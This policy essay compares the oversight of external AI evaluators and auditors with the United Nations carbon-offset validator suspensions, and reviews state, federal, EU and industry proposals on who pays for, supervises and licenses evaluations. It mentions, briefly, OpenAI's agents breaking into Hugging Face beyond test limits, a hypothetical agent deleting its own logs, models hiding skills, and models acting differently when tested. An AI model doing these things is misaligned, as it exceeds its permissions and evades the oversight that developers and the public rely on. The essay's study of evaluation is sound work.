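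OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a 4 August post on outside cybersecurity tests that two of its external testing partners had also identified incidents in which models' activity went beyond the intended limits. It attributed the incidents to the partners' test settings and controls, combined with the growing abilities of recent models. OpenAI added that some of these tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to find out what it can do.

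These incidents raise a question about evaluators' competence, separate from leniency. An evaluator can be good at measuring how well a model hacks and still be poor at containing it. The testing partners deserve some credit for identifying the incidents. But OpenAI's explanation suggests that a setup adequate for one model may be inadequate for a stronger one, so checks on testers' controls would need repeating as models improve. Outsiders also aren't solely to blame, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own.

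Evaluators also have to protect what developers give them. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key for using publicly available models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR (2026) traced the theft to a researcher's personal cloud computer. It cut off the researcher's access, told the AI company concerned, and had a security consultant confirm its findings. It also tightened its rules on keeping credentials and data outside its own systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

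METR disclosed the incidents itself and seems to have handled them well, but the same lapse could have been much more serious at an evaluator holding keys to unreleased models. A developer can set security requirements in its contract with an evaluator, but it has less reason to ask whether the evaluator's tests are demanding enough.

There is also no settled standard for judging the tests. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model's behaviour in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. A regulator today could examine an evaluator's staff and security but would have trouble deciding whether its results were right.

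AI companies are helping to fill the gap themselves. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside tests. The company has run more of these tests than most, so its advice is probably useful, but it also has an interest in which tests become standard.

METR has been cautious about how others describe its work. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older post, described METR's early tests for AI companies as informal pilots. METR wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access but did not yet have them. Its access has since improved a great deal, though mostly through separate agreements with each company.

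### The audits that laws and promises require

The table compares the main arrangements for outside audits and evaluations. "Removal" means someone can stop an auditor or evaluator from doing the work.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | What qualifies an outsider | Who could remove one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | AI developer | AI developer | Competence in AI safety and no other financial tie | AI developer, by hiring another |
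| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Probably the company seeking an assessment | Probably the same company | State standards | Possibly the state, through its registry |
| White House accord | AI developer | Probably the AI developer | Independence, with no further test | AI developer |
| Embedded evaluators | AI developer | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR pays its own way | No agreed standard | AI developer, by ending access |
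| EU code of practice | AI developer | Probably the AI developer | Expertise and adequate security | AI developer |

Illinois's law is the most demanding. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the law's definition, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York had such a requirement.

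The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for that purpose. The law also requires each large developer to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). If a plan promises, for example, a test for biological weapons risks before each release, the auditor would presumably check that the test took place. The law firms' descriptions don't suggest that the auditor must repeat the test.

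Illinois law requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence in the safety of advanced AI models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the results, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says payment for the audit is the only financial tie the law allows. A strict reading could rule out a firm that runs a joint business group with a developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic. It might also raise doubts about an auditor that used a developer's free tokens for its own research.

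In its report, the auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest and describe its methods and the kind of information it examined. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer keeps the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. State officials may therefore start with little more information than the public has.

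California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country. SB 813 seems to give companies a recognised type of assessor without requiring them to hire one.

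While SB 813 was before the legislature, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described verification organisations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system went beyond the legal minimum. The organisation Fathom sponsored the bill, AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it.

An earlier version of the registry bill would have set minimum standards for AI audits under any state law, according to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025). A registry could be a useful check on competence if the state examines applicants and removes those who do poor work. If the state only records their names, the registry will do little more than help companies find an auditor.

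On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), each company promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who would assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection were working as intended.

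The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. Outside auditors will report to an independent committee of each company's board, which must also make sure the company fixes the problems they find. Reporting to the committee could protect an auditor from managers who dislike its findings, especially if the committee also decides whether to keep the auditor. But the accord's published text leaves that decision to the company.

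OpenAI presented its four November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. That claim is plausible because the accord requires so little.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test models that could cause large-scale harm. They are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is practical while there are few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

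A proposed US federal bill, the Obernolte-Trahan bill, would make verification compulsory for the most powerful AI models and have the government license the private verifiers. The verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report at least twice a year to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

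The article supports the bill, arguing that the government shouldn't run the tests itself because reliable tests don't exist yet and private organisations could develop them faster. Licensing would at least let the government remove a poor verifier, which an AI developer has little reason to do if the verifier's reports are favourable.

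## Which lessons of the suspensions apply to AI evaluators?

The lessons about validators' internal management apply to AI evaluators almost unchanged. An evaluator can send the wrong expert, keep poor records or skip its second check as easily as DNV or SGS did, and fewer people are able to notice. The lessons about supervision apply less well. The CDM's Executive Board could open the file of any project, and a project developer had no credits to sell until validators had approved its work. An AI developer can usually release a model without an evaluator's approval, and it decides what the evaluator may see.

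| Failure under the CDM | Position of AI evaluators in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts approved for broad industries | Same weakness in the law, though many evaluators specialise |
| No written trace of the experts' work | Same weakness, with a partial safeguard in Illinois |
| Technical reviews that missed errors | Probably worse, because confidentiality limits who can review |
| Doubtful projects withdrawn out of public view | Worse, because the start of the work is often private too |
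| Spot-check results kept secret | No regular outside checks to report on |
| Little use of sanctions short of suspension | No regulator applying sanctions at all |
| Heavy dependence on a few firms | Same weakness, with much smaller firms |

### Experts, records and second checks

DNV approved experts for a whole industry rather than for the specific kinds of plant they had to judge. Illinois's audit law allows the same mistake because it requires competence in the safety of advanced AI without dividing the subject further. A specialist who can tell whether a model would help someone grow a dangerous virus may not know whether a company's monitoring software would detect an AI agent deleting its own logs.

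*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes that an oversight body approve evaluators for defined categories of work. An organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would need separate approval to assess a model's hacking ability. If no single organisation had enough expertise, several could work together under one accountable lead.

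Specialist evaluators are less likely than DNV was to assign staff who lack the relevant expertise. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. The danger is greater in a yearly audit of a whole company, where one firm has to cover everything from model tests to staff procedures and may use generalists where it lacks specialists.

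Proving competence is also harder in AI than in cement or chemicals. SGS could have hired someone with ten years in a chemical plant, but the most relevant experience in AI often comes from working at the companies under audit. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on the most advanced models hold shares in the companies that make them. They propose barring lead auditors from holding such shares directly, and suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. The CDM Accreditation Panel had the same worry in 2009, when it tried to make validators more impartial without losing people who understood the work.

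Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators directly, as some forensic laboratories do, with test cases hidden among ordinary ones where possible. This would work better for AI than it would have for offsets, because a tester can build a case with a known answer. For example, researchers could train a model to conceal a hacking skill and see whether the evaluator finds it. SGS's habit of counting past participation as competence would have mattered less if anyone had measured results. But Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet an institution or agreed criteria for certifying AI evaluators.

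Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report. Brundage and colleagues cite research finding that a similar rule improved financial audits. A signature makes the lead auditor responsible for the report, but a name alone proves little, as the case of DNV's sector experts showed. DNV's assessors would have needed a record linking each conclusion to a person, a test and the evidence.

AI agents may do some of an AI evaluator's work, a complication that DNV's assessors never faced. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had so much material to read after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Using agents was probably the only way to finish, but an evaluator's file should then show which conclusions rest on an agent's reading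 and who checked it.

Internal review may be harder for AI evaluators than it was for SGS. SGS's reviewers could presumably read the whole project file and still missed contradictions in it. Under METR's confidentiality rules, a colleague reviewing a report on an unreleased model may be unable to see the evidence behind it.

The developer usually sees a draft and can correct mistakes, which helps, but it has much more reason to point out findings that overstate a risk than findings that understate one.

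Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their methods well enough for someone else to repeat the work. They suggest that a supervisor could test an audit's quality by having a separate auditor redo it with the same access. This would require the developer to keep the tested version of the model and give a second team access to it, perhaps months later. An evaluator would benefit from writing both conditions into the first contract.

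### Abandoned work and unpublished checks

TÜV SÜD's withdrawn projects led assessors to its doubtful approvals. Anyone checking an AI evaluator would struggle even to learn that the evaluator had abandoned a job. The companies in METR's study of internal AI agents, for example, could at first have withdrawn without the public knowing. Brundage and colleagues note that the public sometimes does not learn who evaluated a model.

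Under the CDM, outsiders at least saw most projects at the start, when the validator published the design document, so River Resource Hub could list three dams, in Brazil, Kenya and Bhutan, on which it had sent comments to DNV and was still waiting for an opinion. DNV might have rejected one or more of them, but the campaigners couldn't tell, because the CDM website listed only favourable reports.

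A public register of evaluations would fix much of this. An evaluator would enter the developer's name, the subject and the start date, and later record that it had published its report or explain why it had stopped. To avoid revealing an unreleased model, the evaluator could use a codename and add the details after the release. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker that would show each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. The tracker would also need a column for audits that were stopped early.

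Withholding evidence from an evaluator is a less visible way of abandoning an evaluation. To address this, Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper finding, with the missing information described in the report. A CDM validator without enough evidence could leave the file open, and nothing would appear in the public record.

The Board also kept most of its spot-check results private. In 2010, CDM Watch complained that the public could not read important information even about checks that had led to suspensions, and urged the Board to release TÜV SÜD's favourable reports on the projects the company had doubted. Those reports would have let outsiders judge whether TÜV SÜD had addressed its doubts or left them out.

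AI evaluators face no equivalent inspections whose results could be published. California's new laws will eventually create a system that could include them. Organisations that want the state's designation as verifiers must obtain it by 2028, and AI auditors must register by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Neither requirement introduces inspections by itself.

Brundage and colleagues would start sooner, with a privately funded watchdog that publishes assessments of auditors, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Kalkar and colleagues want an official body to review a mix of evaluations, some chosen at random, some because the stakes are high and some because they drew complaints, and to grade each as accepted, accepted with corrections or materially deficient.

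In that scheme, however, trends in evaluators' performance would circulate only in anonymous, aggregate form. An insurer or state agency reading these summaries would know that some evaluators do poor work but not which ones, as with the Board's anonymous spot checks before November 2008. It would be better to publish each grade with the evaluator's name and keep the developer's secrets in the confidential part of the review.

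### Sanctions when evaluators are scarce

The CDM Executive Board did take some steps short of suspending a whole company. When the Korea Environment Corporation failed an assessment of its project work in July 2010, the Board ordered an immediate office visit to check its corrections. It later suspended a validator called JACO in nine listed sectoral scopes.

Kalkar and colleagues propose similar escalating penalties for AI evaluators. An evaluator would get a deadline to fix minor problems, and would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense if the evidence did not support its conclusions. After serious or repeated faults, it could not take new assignments and might lose its approval.

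At present only clients and funders can penalise an AI evaluator, and a client is more likely to drop an evaluator for being severe than for being careless. The Board could, in theory, make a suspended validator replace excess credits, but an AI evaluator has nothing comparable to replace. If an evaluator wrongly clears a model and the developer publishes the model's files for download, nobody can recall the copies.

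A strict supervisor would quickly run short of evaluators. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist safety evaluation of the most advanced models employed only a few hundred people full time. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. These organisations may have grown since then, but suspending one of them would still remove expertise that few others have.

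Frequent model releases would make the shortage worse. DNV's suspension lasted 77 days, and Kalkar and colleagues estimate that a leading developer releases a model about every two months on average. A developer whose evaluator was suspended for that long would have to delay a release, find a replacement in a hurry or go ahead without one. Under the EU's code of practice, suspending an evaluator could relieve developers of the duty to use one, because the code excuses those that searched early and found nobody qualified. An AI regulator would probably have to accept delayed releases, as the CDM Executive Board accepted harm to some projects, and decide in advance which other evaluators could take over.

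### Who can look again?

The CDM Executive Board's greatest advantage as a supervisor was its access to the validators' work. Validators were accountable to the Kyoto countries through the Board, and every favourable report came to it with the supporting documents. The Board used this access too little, but it could use it at any time. When it reinstated DNV in February 2009, it had the Accreditation Panel pick five of the company's submitted projects at random and monitor DNV's work on them.

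Few authorities could do the same with an AI evaluation. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models with the developers' agreement, but that is different from having a right to reopen another evaluator's work. Illinois will receive a redacted copy of each audit. Under the scheme Kalkar and colleagues propose, the oversight body would receive the full report and its evidence.

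Many AI evaluations are easier to check than additionality, which nobody could measure, because a second evaluator can give the same hacking task to the same model and compare the results. Surprise repeat tests like those in Gujarat would therefore suit a large part of AI evaluation. They would work less well for judging whether a model would secretly act against its developer, which is closer to judging additionality, since the model might behave differently in a test than when it matters.

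Two careful evaluators could also disagree because they had different resources. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats access to the model, data and computing power as three resources that together determine how well an audit succeeds. More data and computing power allow more extensive tests and more confident findings. If a developer gave one evaluator two weeks and limited access, and gave another two months and everything it asked for, a gap between their results would be weak evidence about the competence of either.

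### Why an error rate would not work

The Board's performance score would be almost useless for an organisation that produces five reports a year, because one serious error would turn a perfect record into a bad one. The score averaged weighted errors over all requests, and a score of 0.5 led to a notice. An evaluator with no errors would score 0, while one with a single serious error (weight 5) in five reports would score 5 ÷ 5 = 1.0, twice the level that led to a notice.

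The next table shows how often chance would decide the outcome if every report were equally likely to contain one serious error, errors were unrelated, and someone caught all of them.

| True share of reports with a serious error | Chance of a notice after 5 reports | Chance of a notice after 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 3% |
| 10% | 41% | 55% |
| 20% | 67% | More than 99% |

After five reports, nearly a quarter of the evaluators that get one report in 20 wrong would receive a notice, and a third of those that get one in five wrong would have a perfect score. After 100 reports, the score would separate the two groups almost completely.

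The Board had that many cases. It reached final decisions on 111 DNV projects in half a year, and in February 2011 it published a table of returned requests, broken down by validator and covering several hundred cases (CDM Executive Board, 2011). METR, one of the busiest AI evaluators, had listed 22 risk assessments in total by September 2026.

The assumptions behind the table are also generous. An evaluator that uses one flawed method in all five reports makes the same mistake five times, so the score would mostly measure the method. There is no agreed definition of a serious error. If an evaluator reports that a model can't break into a certain kind of server, and six months later a user gets it to do so with a cleverer prompt, the evaluator may have been careless, or the technique may not have existed when the report was written. The Board had a similar problem when rules changed after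 a validator had submitted its report, though it could at least date the change.

With so few reports, a supervisor could read all of them. Repeating every evaluation in full would roughly double the cost, but the supervisor could repeat part of each one. In the Gujarat study, engineers rechecked 20 per cent of readings. For an evaluation of 200 tasks, the same proportion would be 40, which a second team could run on every model tested. Together with planted cases, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, this would produce far more evidence than a yearly score based on five results.

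### A handful of clients, and no right of entry

Most clients brought a validator so little of its work that losing one would have done it little harm. TÜV SÜD had validated 1,147 projects by February 2010, so a client that had brought it five accounted for less than 0.5% of them. Some clients mattered more, such as EcoSecurities at DNV. AI evaluators have far fewer potential clients, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, whereas thousands of offset projects needed validators.

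In other kinds of auditing, rules or guidelines often treat a client as a threat to independence once it pays 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees, according to Brundage and colleagues. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least ten to keep each at 10 per cent, or seven to keep each under 15. Six AI companies signed the White House accord. A firm that audited all six for equal fees and had no other income would earn nearly 17 per cent of its income from each.

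Brundage and colleagues therefore think the limit might have to be higher for AI, or that auditors might need other customers. If half the firm's income came from other customers, each of the six companies would provide about 8 per cent. Those customers would have to be unrelated to the six, because selling the six advice as well would tie the firm to them more closely.

METR was cautious towards companies that paid it nothing, which suggests that payment is not the only problem for AI evaluators. A validator could refuse approval if a developer withheld documents, and the developer would then get no credits, but an AI developer that refuses access can usually release the model anyway. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues.

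Evaluators who work without permission have different difficulties. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises research showing that people who probe models on their own risk losing access or facing legal threats. These risks have led to calls for a legal safe harbour, which would protect research done in good faith. By contrast, International Rivers did not need DNV's permission to visit a river valley or object to a dam.

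Donations also make evaluators dependent on their funders. Evaluators funded by people who worry about AI catastrophe might find it easier to raise money after an alarming report than after a reassuring one. Kalkar and colleagues want safeguards against ideological as well as financial bias, but concede that nobody yet knows how to measure it. They also cite research that found close social ties and shared ideas between evaluators and AI company staff. It is hard to tell which way these influences would bias any particular report.

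### Payment, access, supervision or liability

Researchers who agree that outside evaluation is too weak disagree about what to fix first. Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed case for changing who pays. Under their plan, the law would require AI companies to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid with a work plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were good enough. Payment would depend on finishing agreed stages, with no bonus for finding faults. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

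This design answers some of the Accreditation Panel's objections to having the Board hire validators. Bids would show which evaluators had staff free, for example. Legislation could settle who was liable, as a US draft bill of June 2026 tried to do by protecting licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. But the administrative burden would be heavier than anything the panel described. Besides the fund, the plan needs an oversight body, a certifying body and an arbitration authority, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these institutions don't exist. The plan also covers companies that only use AI, which would give the institutions more work but make them take longer to set up.

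An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a lighter version, in which AI companies would voluntarily pool money in an AI Assessment Fund that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. Kalkar and colleagues illustrate the limits of voluntary funding with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, enough for six years, but the board still relies on Meta for later contributions.

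Charnock and colleagues treat access as the first priority. They argue that the gravest risks now depend on how companies use AI internally, which evaluators testing a model from outside cannot see. They ask AI developers to begin immediately with continuous assessments by evaluators who have the same access as employees doing similar work. A developer that refused a request would have to explain why.

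Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report publicly at least every three months and be allowed to say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious concerns that managers left unresolved would go to the company's board or another oversight body. A government body would be brought in later, for cases where the other measures had failed.

The arrangement's main attraction is that it can start without new laws. Its weakness is that the developer still hosts the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedded evaluation will make it normal to assess AI on the companies' terms. The dispute over publication rights at OpenAI and Anthropic gives that fear some support, but the short visits to both companies uncovered faults that outside testing would probably have missed. The CDM offers little guidance here because access was seldom a problem for validators.

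Brundage and colleagues emphasize standards and supervision most. They recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body would set standards with government approval, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. The paper also defines four levels of assurance to show readers how much an auditor could check. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet technically feasible.

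The report is more cautious about payment than about supervision. It warns that auditors who compete for clients may end up "rubber stamping", and it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. But it found little evidence on how well other payment models work, and recommends none yet. Its many co-authors included staff from METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, so it draws on practical knowledge, but some of them have a stake in who may audit and on what terms. Four of the co-authors also joined Charnock in writing the case for embedded assessments, so these positions differ mainly in emphasis.

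Supporters of licensed private verifiers are more comfortable with client payment. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes their view that verifiers understand the technology better than any agency, that competition keeps their methods current, and that the government can revoke the licence of one that grades too easily. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts the last claim. He argues that a public body able to judge the verifiers' technical work could do much of it itself, which would largely remove the reason for hiring private verifiers.

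The CDM's record doesn't fully support either side. Weil underestimates how much a supervisor can catch without redoing the work. The UN secretariat sent back about a quarter of the registration requests it examined in early 2011, mostly by reading files and asking for missing evidence. But the CDM also approved many wind farms that probably didn't need its credits, though its supervisor could have refused every one. Governments have therefore already tried client payment under a supervisor that can reject the work, with poor results, although the Board was also slow and secretive and seldom used its other powers.

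Weil would have the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would do the verifying or hire specialists for it, because they would lose money if they judged the risk badly. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and make sure that insurers could pay. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, an American product tester that fire insurers supported from 1894, when electricity was new and causing fires in buildings. The Institute for Law and AI lists tools an insurer can use, such as requiring clients to meet safety standards, charging safer clients lower premiums, and carrying out audits.

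The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but a lenient insurer would lose money on claims. This incentive to be strict weakens as potential losses grow beyond what the policy covers. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, while the policy pays at most $5 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $5 million, so the premium would reflect only a twentieth of the expected loss. Weil accepts that insurance can't price the most extreme risks. He would keep public oversight for those, make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and consider making all the leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused.

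By mid-2010, the CDM's rule on replacing credits had never been used, largely because nobody was establishing which credits were excessive. Liability should work better for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim noticed the intrusion and had records of it. It would do little if a model helped someone commit a crime and nobody traced the help back to it.
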